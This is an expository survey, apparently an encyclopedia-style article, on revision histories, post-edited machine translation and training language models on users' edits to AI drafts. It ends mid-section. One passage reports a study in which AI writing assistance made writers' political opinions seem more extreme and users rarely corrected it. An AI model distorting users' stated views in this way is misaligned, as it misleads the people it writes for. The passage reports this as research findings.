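# Revision histories as records of humans correcting machine output

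## What a revision history records and when an edit is a correction

A revision history is the stored sequence of versions of a text or program, with a record of who changed what and when. Wikipedia keeps one for every article, and version control software keeps one for every programming project. Some translation projects also store the translation system's raw output alongside the version the translator delivered. When a machine wrote one version and a person wrote the next, the history shows what the person kept and what they changed. Researchers use such records to train and test AI systems.

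A revision history records changes but seldom the reasons for them. Someone may change a sentence because it is wrong, because they would have put it differently, or because the text now has to serve another purpose. These edits look alike in the history, so anyone who wants to treat edits as corrections first needs some idea of how many of them are.

### One sentence and its correction

The basic unit of this data is the correction triple: the context, the machine's output, and the version a person left after editing it. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, had four native English speakers repair the output of two Arabic–English translation systems. One sentence began "The expert who requested anonymity said that", and the system went on:

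> the situation of the matter is linked to the dead bodies

The editor kept the opening and changed the rest to:

> the matter is linked to the condition of the dead bodies

The context is the Arabic original. These editors knew no Arabic and worked from human translations of the original, but someone making a post-edit (a machine translation corrected by a person) can normally see the source text.

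Edit distance measures how much an editor changed by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Here, deleting the three words "situation of the" and inserting the three words "condition of the" further along makes six edits. The corrected sentence has 18 words, including its opening, so the edits equal 33% of its length (6/18).

The standard measure for post-edits, the human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER), comes out lower because it counts moving a whole run of words as one edit. The repair then takes two edits, moving "matter is linked to the" to the front of the clause, right after its first "the", and replacing "situation" with "condition". The HTER is 2/18, or 11%. *Sentence-level quality estimation by predicting HTER as a multi-component metric* (2017) uses this formula, dividing the number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and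 moves by the length of the corrected version. Snover and colleagues had instead divided by the average length of the independent human translations, because "crafty annotators" could otherwise lower their score by writing long corrections.

HTER measures how much an editor changed and is a poor guide to how bad the error was. *MLQE-PE* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) contains post-edits in eleven language pairs, along with quality ratings from professional translators. One Chinese output described a man in a cage rubbing a rusted pub, where the English had rusted bars. The raters gave it 33 points out of 100, but the main repair was a single noun and the HTER was only 0.33. Another output, about two fighters who leave each other comatose, was stiff but had the right meaning. It got 73 points, yet the editor rewrote it so thoroughly that the HTER reached 1.00. The correlation between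 ratings and HTER ranged from −0.76 for Romanian–English to −0.14 for English–Japanese, where −1 would be perfect agreement.

The share of texts that people edited does not show how much they changed in each one. In *Aya Dataset* (2024), a multilingual collection of prompts and answers, editors told to make minimal changes altered 84.5% of the machine-translated French prompts and 86.5% of the Russian ones. But the average HTER, which measures the amount of editing relative to the length of the text, was 5.56% for French and 37.43% for Russian.

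### Diffs, reverts and pull requests

A diff shows the differences between two versions and marks the removed and added words. Wikipedia and GitHub, the website where many programmers store and share code, both rely on diffs to check changes, but at different times.

On Wikipedia, an edit usually appears at once, and other people check it afterwards. If they object, they can revert it by restoring an earlier version of the page, which cancels the edits made since. Wikipedia's *Help:Reverting* page counts any edit with this effect as a revert, however it is made. It also includes partial reverts, which restore one passage and leave other contributions alone.

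On GitHub, changes are checked before they become part of the project. A contributor saves changes in steps called commits, then opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch (a working copy of the project) into another. The project's maintainers and other contributors review the pull request by reading the diff and discussing it line by line. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, a reviewer finishes by commenting, approving or requesting changes. The contributor can then add more commits. Finally, a maintainer either merges the pull request, which makes the change part of the project, or closes it. When a machine opened the pull request, any human corrections made before the merge are in the commits added after it was opened.

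### Kept, edited, rejected or ignored

Four things can happen to a machine's output: people keep it as it is, edit it, reject it, or never look at it.

An editor who leaves machine output unchanged may have approved it or may have missed an error. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had two groups correct French machine translations of English abstracts on language technology. The first group was 16 researchers in the field, whom the team encouraged to edit their own abstracts, and the second was four translators and linguists. The team then checked what happened to each error in 24 texts that both groups had edited. The researchers had left 68 of 353 errors untouched (19%), and the second group 131 of 358 (37%). Familiarity with the subject seems to matter, although with only four people in the second group, one inattentive editor could shift its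 figure considerably. Snover and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem. When a second person checked their editors' corrected sentences, the changes averaged 0.63 words per sentence and mostly fixed oversights such as wrong verb agreement.

In the same small French sample, about six in ten edits corrected a mistake. The researchers made 417 changes, of which 255 (61%) were corrections. Another 99 replaced one correct wording with another, 30 replaced one mistake with another, and 33 introduced a mistake into correct text. The translators corrected a mistake in 64% of their changes.

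Many of the remaining changes are preferential edits, which reflect the editor's taste rather than correct an error. How common they are depends heavily on the kind of text. *Confident but Wrong* (2026), a study of Sinhala post-edits, used a language model to classify 200 edits from each of three domains. The model classed 49.5% of the edits to literary texts as purely stylistic, while a manual check of news edits found mostly repairs to punctuation and spelling. Editors also disagree about what needs fixing. For *skLEP* (2025), a Slovak test set, other annotators reviewed 30 sentences that a native speaker had chosen to post-edit and thought that only 14 needed it.

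The editing software can itself prompt edits. In *QE4PE* (2025), English–Italian translators who saw possibly faulty words highlighted edited more than twice as much as those who saw no highlights, whichever method had placed the highlights.

Sometimes a translation is edited because the need has changed. Machine Translate's *Post-editing (human translation)* distinguishes light post-editing, which aims only to get the meaning across, from full post-editing, which aims for the quality of a human translation. If a company wants the gist of a report for its staff and later decides to publish it, a translator will rework sentences that were good enough for the staff.

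A rejection is often no clearer a verdict than an edit. GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request* gives two ordinary reasons to close a pull request without merging it, neither of which means the code was bad: nobody needs the change any more, or another branch has another solution. On Wikipedia, a revert to an old version can remove good edits made after the bad one. The "rollback" button, which some editors have, undoes one user's entire latest run of edits and adds an automatic summary that gives no reason. The data therefore contains many proposals that somebody closed or removed without recording why. Merges aren't final either, since maintainers can revert them later.

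Outputs that nobody looked at are the hardest to find, because a page history can look the same whether fifty people read and accepted a bot's sentence or nobody opened the page. GitHub is somewhat better because it records approvals and leaves unanswered pull requests open. Without such records, anyone who counts unedited text as good may be counting text that nobody read.

### Knowing that a machine wrote it

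In most revision histories, we cannot assume, as we have so far, that a machine produced the work being revised. Most Wikipedia reverts undo edits made by people, and most archived code reviews are of code that people wrote. Anyone looking for corrections of machine output must first separate that output from human work.

AI agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September 2026, over 40% of the total and up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's own count, reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, examined 1,226 long-established projects and found an agent's signature on about 6% of commits made between June 2025 and August 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable because one counts pull requests and the other counts commits, in different sets of projects, and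 the second includes only agents that identified themselves.

The simplest evidence of machine authorship is a bot account. Devin, GitHub's Copilot and Google's Jules are coding agents (programs that carry out programming tasks largely on their own) that open pull requests from their own accounts. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and usually Cursor work under the developer's account. A search for bot accounts therefore misses most of what they do. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) combined several methods to find 850,157 Claude Code commits. The account search alone found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%.

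On Wikipedia, a researcher can make the opposite mistake and count human edits as bot edits by assuming that every edit hidden from the list of recent changes came from a bot. During a flood of vandalism, administrators may mark a vandal's edits and their own reverts so that these are hidden along with the bots' edits.

Agents that use a person's account often add a signature, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. *AgenTag* (2026) reports that AIDev, a widely used dataset of agent-written pull requests, identifies Claude Code's pull requests only by this line, so it cannot include unsigned ones as agent work. Claude Code users can replace the line with any text, and Cursor users can turn theirs off. Some agent-written pull requests therefore end up in the comparison group. Horikawa and colleagues cite a check of 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labels as human, which found explicit marks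 of an agent in 5.0% of them.

Tools also leave tags outside the text, such as a settings file in the project or a branch name that starts with "codex/". Researchers disagree about what these tags prove. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* accepts the branch name as sufficient evidence. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, do not, because any user can choose such a name. Their stricter rule excluded 38% of about 4.6 million candidate pull requests, nearly all because there was no other evidence. The same pull request can therefore count as agent work in one study and be left out of another. A settings file is even weaker evidence, because it shows that somebody set up the tool but not which changes the tool made.

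When every mark is gone, statistical detectors can still guess the author from the content. Horikawa and colleagues trained several on commits whose signatures they had removed. Given one agent commit and one human commit, the best detector scored the agent's higher about 86% of the time. But agent commits were rare in these projects, and at their real share, at most a third of the commits that a detector flagged came from a known agent. (Some of the apparent false alarms may be agent commits whose users had removed the signature, so the true share could be higher.) The detectors also relied mainly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change. Claude Code's typical message was 73 words long and a human's was 10, so programmers who write long messages are more likely to be mistaken for agents.

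Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute in which the maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request as probably AI-generated. The pull request added 8,770 lines across 95 files and had no signature. The contributor replied that AI had only autocompleted some of the code. More than 240 users sided with the maintainer, but nothing in the revision history shows who was right.

The source of the corrections also needs checking. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests and found that at least 8.8% of them had received a review from an AI. A dataset of "human corrections" that includes every review comment will therefore contain some comments written by AI about agent-written code.

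### How edits differ from bought preferences

AI developers also collect judgments directly by paying annotators to choose the better of two outputs. Each choice becomes a preference label. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that an editor instead gets one text and writes the second, intending it to be better, so the preference is there "by construction". They see this as an advantage in translation, where earlier research had found that annotators agree less when they compare two outputs than when they rate each on a five-point scale.

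The argument is good as far as intentions go. But the editors in the French study spoiled correct wording in about 8% of their changes, and a label that rests on intention has those cases the wrong way round. Bought ratings make such slips easier to catch. Fomicheva and colleagues had three translators score every sentence, and when the scores lay more than 30 points apart they brought in another rater. An ordinary revision history often has one editor per change and no second opinion. What it offers in return is a correction from someone who had a use for the text, together with the wording they wanted. (Pay as such is not the difference. Fomicheva and colleagues paid for their post-edits too.)

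The two kinds of record also suit different training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce target texts. With correction triples, the target is the person's edited version.

Preference optimization trains a model to rate one of two outputs above the other. In a correction triple, the person's version is the preferred output and the machine's original is the rejected one.

Text that people kept unchanged can serve as a target, but it doesn't provide a pair of machine output and human correction. Such text can make up much of a dataset. In the English–Russian post-edits that Berger and colleagues used, 56.7% of the segments had no edits, compared with 6.4% in the English–German ones. Translation businesses often lose the pairs because they publish the post-edit and throw away the machine's version.

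## Training on users' edits to AI drafts

A writing assistant can easily keep both versions of a text, because the user edits the draft in the same program that wrote it. Someone asks for an email, gets a draft, changes what they don't like and sends the result. It is clear which version the machine wrote, and the user has a reason to get the text right. The hard part is deciding what the assistant should learn from the change.

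### Describing a user's taste in words

One option is to leave the language model unchanged and learn a description of the user's preferences. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced CIPHER, a system that does this. After an edit, CIPHER prompts a language model for a preference that would explain the change, such as a liking for bullet points, and stores it with a numerical summary of the document. When the user brings a new document, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier ones, merges their stored preferences and adds the result to the prompt. The user can read and correct this description, which is hardly possible with a model's weights.

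In the main tests, GPT-4 played the user. Its instructions contained a hidden preference for each type of document, such as brief bullet points for a Wikipedia page or a short, informal email without a closing for a personal problem. In each of 200 rounds, GPT-4 edited the draft only if it judged that the draft didn't meet the preference. Compared with a system that learned nothing, CIPHER cut the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Putting the true preference in the prompt cut it by 86% and 94%, so CIPHER could still improve a lot on summaries.

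Two simpler methods inferred a single preference for all types of document. On summaries, they led to 20% and 35% more editing than learning nothing. A real edit history that mixes letters to friends with reports to a manager could mislead an assistant in the same way.

Fewer edits are also weak evidence that the system has understood the user. When Gao and colleagues tested four versions of CIPHER on emails, the version with the lowest edit distance identified the right preference least often (in 36% of rounds; guessing would give 25%), and the one with the highest did so most often (49%). The runs varied a lot, so the exact order may be due to chance. But in *PREDICT*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024) also found a correlation below 0.5 between edit distance and preference accuracy in this test environment, and built a replacement environment.

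### Three readings of one edit

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, adapted the same two tasks but trained the model itself. They observe that a single edit supports three kinds of training, which researchers usually study separately. Here x is the context, y is the machine's draft and y′ is the user's version. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training writes y in that context, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the original model, which wrote the drafts.

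Supervised fine-tuning, with the user's version as the target, maximizes the average, over all edits in the data, of

> log π(y′ | x)

This raises the probability of the whole email that the user sent, including any sentences they never read.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the usual form of preference optimization, maximizes the average of

> log σ( β log [π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] )

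Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from the original. The first logarithm measures how much training has raised the probability of the user's version, and the second does the same for the draft. The expression grows as the gap between them widens. (Translation researchers apply the same method to post-edits.)

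Supervised fine-tuning gives an unedited draft the same weight as any other target. In DPO, the draft and the final version are identical, so their terms in the formula cancel and the pair has no effect on training. Supervised fine-tuning is therefore riskier for a developer who cannot tell approved drafts from unread ones.

The remaining method treats the edit distance between y and y′ as a cost, c. It first trains a separate model, f, to predict the cost of a draft by minimizing the average of (f(x, y) − c)². Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that its own new drafts have a low expected value of

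> f(x, y) + β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where the second term is a penalty for straying from the original model. Since f may be badly wrong about drafts unlike any in the data, Misra and colleagues replace its prediction with the highest cost that is still consistent with the data. That is impractical to compute for a large model, and they never ran this method.

The cost method also discards the user's wording and records only the amount of editing, which, as with HTER, is a poor measure of how bad an error was. A scorer can learn more from the edits themselves. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) reports that models trained on experts' edits to score writing beat leading language models on a benchmark of writing quality.

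### The balance equation

DPO is based on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which every option has a score and the chance that someone prefers one option to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The usual theory assumes that both options came from the same model. With edits, the user produces one text by revising the other, so it isn't obvious that the theory still applies.

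Misra and colleagues show that it does if users obey what they call the balance equation. Leaving out the context x, which stays the same throughout, it reads

> q(y → y′) / q(y′ → y) = π★(y′) / π★(y)

The left side compares the chance that a user turns y into y′ with the chance that a user would turn y′ into y. On the right, π★ is the ideal model, only in the sense that its drafts need the least editing after accounting for the penalty for differing from the original model.

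Suppose the ideal model would write version B of an email three times as often as version A. Under the equation, users who get A must then change it to B three times as often as users who get B change it to A. If the original model writes A and B equally often, B will be the user's version in three out of four pairs of A and B in the data.

The general result takes only a few more steps. A pair of texts can enter the data in two ways. Either the model wrote y and the user turned it into y′, which has probability π₀(y) × q(y → y′), or the reverse happened, with probability π₀(y′) × q(y′ → y). Dividing the first probability by the sum of both gives the chance that y′ is the user's version. The balance equation lets us replace the q terms with π★ terms, and π★(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(−c(y)/β), where c(y) is the expected edit distance for draft y. The π₀ factors then cancel, which leaves

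> chance that y′ is the user's version = σ( [c(y) − c(y′)] / β )

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with a text's score falling as its expected edit distance rises. (The paper's own last line omits the division by β.)

Misra and colleagues add a second condition, that users must have at least some minimum chance, γ, of turning any draft they get into the best possible text in one edit.

I don't expect real users to meet either condition exactly. The balance equation needs edits to run in both directions, so someone who cuts two paragraphs from a draft would also have to add the same two paragraphs back, word for word, now and then when given the short version. Partial edits make the other condition hard to meet. A user with only a minute to spare fixes the greeting and leaves the rambling middle, so they have almost no chance of producing the best possible email.

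Errors that users don't see are a different problem, because the balance equation can hold even when the result is bad. If nobody notices a wrong date, nobody edits it, so the training objective doesn't penalize it and the "ideal" model can still get the date wrong.

### Faults that users leave in

There is good evidence that people leave in text they would object to. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then wrote its own version from each person's rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the team asked the writers to edit this version until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed it only 23% of the time, usually slightly. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own.

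Other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing which were which. The AI versions, edits included, made the writers' political opinions seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. Most writers had said they did not want this. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warning them that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme did not reliably make them edit more.

The writers may have been more careless than usual because they weren't going to send these paragraphs to a colleague or publish them under their own names. But the result is evidence against assuming that an unedited draft is a good one. When Röttger and colleagues used a trained scoring model to pick AI paragraphs that distorted the writer's position less, users accepted those paragraphs less often. Training an assistant to minimize editing would therefore push it toward distorting the writer's position more.

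### When each method should win

For each training method, Misra and colleagues prove a theorem about how much data it needs to come close to the ideal model.

Supervised fine-tuning leaves an error that more data cannot remove, because it trains the model to imitate edited drafts, which may still fall short of the ideal. Under the two conditions, an edit closes at least a share γ of the gap between the original model and the ideal one. At most about a tenth of the gap remains if users reach the best text at least 90% of the time, but up to nine tenths may remain if they do so only 10% of the time. This method is the best choice when the remaining error is too small to matter, either because users usually reach the best text or because the original model was already nearly right.

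DPO has no such leftover error. It learns from the direction of the edits, so in theory it can reach the ideal even when users only partly correct the drafts. But the balance equation must hold, and the data must cover the kinds of text the trained model might write. DPO can need far fewer examples than the other methods when coverage is good, but the number rises steeply if coverage is poor or training can move the model far from the original.

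The theorem for the cost method assumes that the original model writes near-ideal drafts reasonably often and that the cost follows a pattern simple enough to learn. A user who objects only to long emails would produce such a pattern. The theorem doesn't use the balance equation. For all three methods, halving the acceptable error requires about four times as much data.

The claim about DPO is the most surprising of these. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues instead that the quality of the preferred texts limits what DPO can achieve, and that a model is unlikely to write much better than those texts. If so, training on half-finished edits would only partly improve the assistant. Misra and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming the balance equation and good coverage, so the disagreement depends on whether real data comes close to meeting those assumptions.

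### The experiment with strong and weak users

To test the theory, Misra and colleagues had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, write drafts, while a larger one, Qwen3 32B, played the user. Each type of document again had a hidden list of preferences. A "strong" user applied the whole list in every edit, while a "weak" user applied a random selection from it, perhaps making a summary brief and ignoring the other preferences. Both kinds of user edit toward the same ideal text, but the weak one takes longer to reach it.

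Each kind of user edited 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails for training. The trained models then wrote drafts for 200 test rounds, always for a strong user, and the team repeated this three times. The table shows the average edit distance divided by the draft's length, so a score of 1 means the number of word edits equaled the number of words in the draft. The labels "strong" and "weak" in the table refer to the user who supplied the training data.

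| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combined loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As predicted, supervised fine-tuning on strong users' edits reduced editing of summaries by over 40%, while fine-tuning on weak users' edits hardly reduced it.

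The results for DPO are mixed. On emails it did equally well with both kinds of training data, which the theory predicts and which is hard to reconcile with a strict limit set by the quality of the edits. On summaries from strong users it did worse than no training at all, which the theory does not predict. On summaries from weak users it did better than supervised fine-tuning (0.83 against 0.93), but the scores were nearly equal (0.78 and 0.77) when the team replaced the test user with another language model, Llama 3.3 70B.

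Part of the trouble may be that DPO tended to produce models that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. The team cut off the repetition before measuring, but the remaining text could still be bad. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes a weakness that could contribute. The DPO formula depends only on the gap in probability between the draft and the user's edited version, so training can lower the probability of both, as long as the draft's falls further. The lost probability then goes to other texts, which may be nothing like what the user wrote.

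The combined loss adds a weighted supervised formula to the DPO formula. (The paper prints the sum as a quantity to minimize, though both parts are to be maximized.) The supervised part directly rewards the model for giving the user's version a high probability, which counteracts this weakness. The combined loss was by far the best method on summaries, but on emails from weak users it was no better than no training. Misra and colleagues suspect they chose the weight badly, because they picked the settings that best predicted a held-out set of edits, and these may not be the settings that lead to the least editing.

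### Choosing a model while people use it

A developer usually doesn't know in advance whether their users are strong or weak. Misra and colleagues therefore train a model with each method and use a bandit algorithm to choose among the models during the test rounds. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler wants to find the best machine but has to pay for every try.

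The algorithm first uses each model once. From then on it picks the model with the lowest value of

> average cost so far − α √(log t / N)

where t is the number of the round, N is how often the algorithm has used that model, and α is a constant. The part after the minus sign is large for a model with few tries, so the algorithm comes back to it occasionally in case its early results were bad luck. The models themselves don't change, unlike coding assistants that companies retrain on live user behavior.

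The bandit is best understood as a safeguard against bad results. It avoided the worst results of supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but the combined loss did better in three of the four settings. Misra and colleagues emphasize that the bandit had the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best method, but its shortfall of 0.159 and the combined loss's 0.161 are effectively tied given how much the runs varied. If one model is always best, the bandit will do slightly worse than that model because it also tries the others.

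### How people differ from simulated users

A language model with a written list of preferences made every edit in this experiment, in both training and testing. The lists concern style and format, so a summary with a false claim in the right style could receive no edits. The simulated weak users make only partial edits, but they choose at random what to ignore, whereas a real person might always miss the same kind of error. Misra and colleagues leave a study with people to future work.

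Gao and colleagues included a small test with human editors. Three people edited 20 summaries, some from CIPHER and some from a system that knew the true preference. The total edit distance was 211 for CIPHER and 98 for the other system. But the team had told the editors which preference to apply, so they weren't expressing their own.

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of Gao and colleagues' setup with GPT-4o as the user, then with people, who revised ten summaries for either children or busy managers. One system put earlier pairs of drafts and edits into the prompt, and another kept a written list of preferences. Both systems improved after a single edit from the simulated users and then stopped improving, but the system that used earlier pairs showed no significant improvement with people.

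The written list did reduce editing over time, but only eight people used that system, and all of them seem to have cut sentences and done little rewording. Cutting was common among the other participants too. Their summaries for children averaged 88 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 157 for GPT-4o's. GPT-4o also had a more extreme and consistent style, which makes its preferences easier to infer.

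The study is too small to show that learning from edits fails with people. Only 30 of the 76 recruits remained in the analysis, partly because Gröner and Chiou assumed that the first summary always needed work and excluded 16 people who had left it unchanged. Both systems were also simpler than CIPHER, and neither involved fine-tuning. Still, participants tended to cut text, which is the kind of one-way edit that the balance equation rules out, and a language model in the user's role did this much less.

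### Edits from real work

Studies with real users' edits are rare, partly because the data is private. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) had 144,000 real exchanges between patients and clinicians for training, but no edited drafts. So they estimated how much clinicians would edit AI drafts by comparing the drafts with replies that clinicians had written themselves.

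On one test set, supervised fine-tuning raised the share of the draft that matched the clinician's reply from 7% to 15%, but the share of the reply that the draft covered fell from 26% to 16%. A clinician would have less to delete but more to add, which a single edit distance does not show. The estimate also assumes that clinicians would turn every draft into what they would have written alone, which the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study did not do.

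Airbnb has trained on edits from daily use. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes notes while support staff talk to customers. Staff can correct the notes as they appear. In one example, the system wrote that a guest "expressed his desire to request a refund", and the employee shortened this to "wanted to refund". The system adds the corrected note to the prompt for the next one, and the original and corrected versions can later serve as training data.

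The team trained the model on 8,000 examples with ORPO, which, like the combined loss, uses the preferred text both as a target and in a comparison. GPT-4o scored the results, and the model's overall score rose from 0.879 to 0.885. The gain was statistically significant but small, and nearly all of it came from more complete notes. The model had already trained on 30,000 other examples, so it had less room to improve.

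Wu and colleagues kept only pairs in which the edit had clearly improved the note, and they had a strong language model rewrite edited notes that failed a quality check. Some of the gain may therefore come from that model rather than from the staff's edits.

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) show why such filtering matters in *Actionable Feedback*, a study of 30,000 real medical visits for which an AI tool drafted notes from the conversation. They estimate that over 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contain an addition that nothing in the model's input supports. The clinician may have seen a test result or spoken to a colleague. Even when the addition is correct, a model trained on it without the test result in its input learns to make up test results.

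The team could not publish the real notes, so they tested this on a public collection of hospital records. GPT-5.5 acted as the editor, adding details from the summaries that clinicians had written. The team then fine-tuned three small models on the edited versions. All three covered more of what clinicians consider important but also made more unsupported claims. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5.

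Splitting each edit into its separate changes and undoing the unsupported ones before training kept most of the gains and largely prevented the loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared the models' summaries of ten hospital stays. In eight, they judged the original model's summary better supported than that of the model trained on raw edits. In nine, they judged the summary from the model trained on filtered edits at least as well supported as the original model's.

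Personal preferences were harder to filter out. Jeong and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 label each change as a general improvement or one clinician's preference, and its labels matched the nurse practitioners' on only 13 of 25 changes. The nurse practitioners all agreed with one another on 16 of the 25.

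## Post-edited machine translation

Translators were correcting machine output long before anyone corrected chatbots, and the largest public record of their corrections comes from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. WMT runs shared tasks, in which research teams compete using data the organizers release. Two of these tasks rely on translators' corrections, called post-edits. In automatic post-editing, a system gets a source text and its machine translation and tries to correct the translation as a person would. In quality estimation, a system predicts how good a translation is without a human translation to compare it with.

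Professional translators wrote the post-edits. Escribe, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2026) note in *APEX-VW* that the WMT sets differ substantially from year to year in subject, machine translation quality and working conditions. The English–German set from 2020 consists of Wikipedia sentences, and the editors' changes to its test portion equal 36% of the text's length. The English–Russian set from 2019 comes from the localization of Microsoft Office, and the corresponding figure is 17%. The texts, systems and purposes all differed, so these figures don't mean that the German output was twice as bad.

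Translators were instructed to do light post-editing for some research collections outside the shared tasks and full post-editing for others, so pooling these collections mixes corrections made to different standards.

The languages now extend well beyond European ones. *IndicQE-APE* (Kanojia, Sindhujan and colleagues, 2026) merges WMT releases from 2020 to 2024 with an extended English–Malayalam collection. It contains 126,754 segments, mostly single sentences, and 73,829 of them have a post-edit. English–Marathi supplies the most post-edits, with 22,189. The others are of translations from English into Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam, and into English from Estonian, Nepali and Sinhala. Before the team merged duplicates, there were 234,446 entries, so a developer who trains on one release and tests on another may be testing on sentences the model has already seen.

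### Which errors people correct

A post-edit shows where the editor stepped in but not what kind of error they saw. In Kanojia and colleagues' main collection, only 2,327 segments, all English–Hindi, have errors sorted by type. In the newest WMT data, from the 2026 human evaluation, annotators marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems and graded 49% of them as major, but *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the error-type field is always empty. Researchers therefore have to infer from indirect evidence how the types of error changed from one generation of systems to the next.

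Statistical systems built translations out of short stored phrases and often got the word order wrong. The 2006 Arabic–English sentence about the dead bodies needed a run of words moved to the front of its clause. The neural systems that replaced them write more fluently, and their errors more often involve meaning and word choice. *Student post-editing corpora* (Lefer and Bodart, 2025) examines 107 French texts that translation students produced by correcting the output of a neural version of DeepL. Most of the errors left in the finished texts involved vocabulary and terminology or content. Because these errors survived editing, the figures partly reflect what students find hard to spot.

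For the APEX-VW corpus, Escribe and colleagues used four commercial systems, one of them based on GPT-5, to translate British health service documents into Spanish. Professional editors then replaced 9,523 words (54% of all changes), inserted 6,790 (39%) and deleted 1,285 (7%), which made the text about 11% longer. Escribe and colleagues take this as a sign that the editors often spelled things out or restructured sentences. Some insertions may also restore content that the machine left out, but the counts do not distinguish the two.

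*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence on translations by large language models. Automatic correctors edited translations, mostly from such models. Substitutions typically made up more than half of their changes, and moves were the rarest. Lavie and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is now word choice, though a program that tends to swap synonyms would produce the same pattern. They also mention problems that came with language models, such as wordy output and text in the wrong language. In Egyptian Arabic, annotators marked many whole segments as wrong because the system had used another dialect.

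### Necessary and unnecessary edits

To judge an edit, someone has to decide whether the machine was wrong at that point and whether the new wording is right. Lefer and Bodart built their annotation scheme on these two questions. A teacher first marks the errors in the machine translation. The scheme then classes a student's change to a marked error as successful, incomplete or unsuccessful, and an unchanged error as a missing edit. A change to correct text can improve it, make no difference or introduce an error.

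The full collection contains 280 English–French legal and financial texts by master's students. Successful edits were the most common, followed by missing edits and then changes to text that was already correct.

In the 107 texts that Lefer and Bodart studied more closely, first-year students fixed 27 errors per 1,000 tokens and missed 26, while second-year students fixed 54 and missed 22. The progress is probably smaller than the doubling in fixes implies. Misses fell by only 4, which suggests that the second-year texts had more marked errors to begin with. Teachers marked only the errors they expected their students to catch, so the true number of misses is likely higher. Even in the second year, about 30 errors per 1,000 tokens remained, and some finished texts were worse than the raw machine translation.

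All ten students whose work Lefer and Bodart could follow across both years fixed more errors in the second year. Some also missed fewer errors and introduced fewer new ones, while others improved on neither.

The translators and linguists in the French study of research abstracts also missed many errors and made many changes that corrected nothing, so experience doesn't remove the problem. People who look at the same translation often disagree about what is wrong with it. For 14 language pairs at WMT 2025, two rounds of annotation of the same translations marked a similar number of errors, but often in different places. Agreement averaged 47 on a scale where 100 means that the marked characters and their severity match exactly. It was 12 for English–Japanese and English–Chinese and 18 for English–Czech. The highest figure, 93 for English–Maasai, is less meaningful because annotators frequently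 marked entire segments as wrong. One person's post-edit of a fairly good translation may therefore be just one of several defensible opinions.

APEX-VW suggests that two professionals can edit very different amounts even when both work to a standard of publishable quality. One edited the DeepL and ModernMT translations and changed between 6% and 10% of the text. The other edited output from Language Weaver and the GPT-5 system and changed between 34% and 55%. Because the editors worked on different documents and systems, it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the editor. But it would be surprising if GPT-5's Spanish needed about four times as much repair as DeepL's, so the editors' habits probably explain a good part of it.

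Unnecessary edits also end up in the data for quality estimation. WMT produces word-level labels by aligning each machine translation with its post-edit and tagging every substituted or deleted word as bad. This method does not distinguish preferential edits from corrections. If an editor replaces "begin" with "start", "begin" is tagged as bad, and a model trained on such labels learns to flag correct words.

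### The wording that editors leave in place

Even an editor who catches every error keeps the machine's wording wherever it is acceptable. Researchers call the traces this leaves post-editese. In *Post-editese*, Toral (2019) looked for these traces by comparing post-edits with translations people wrote from scratch. One of his measures is lexical variety, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words.

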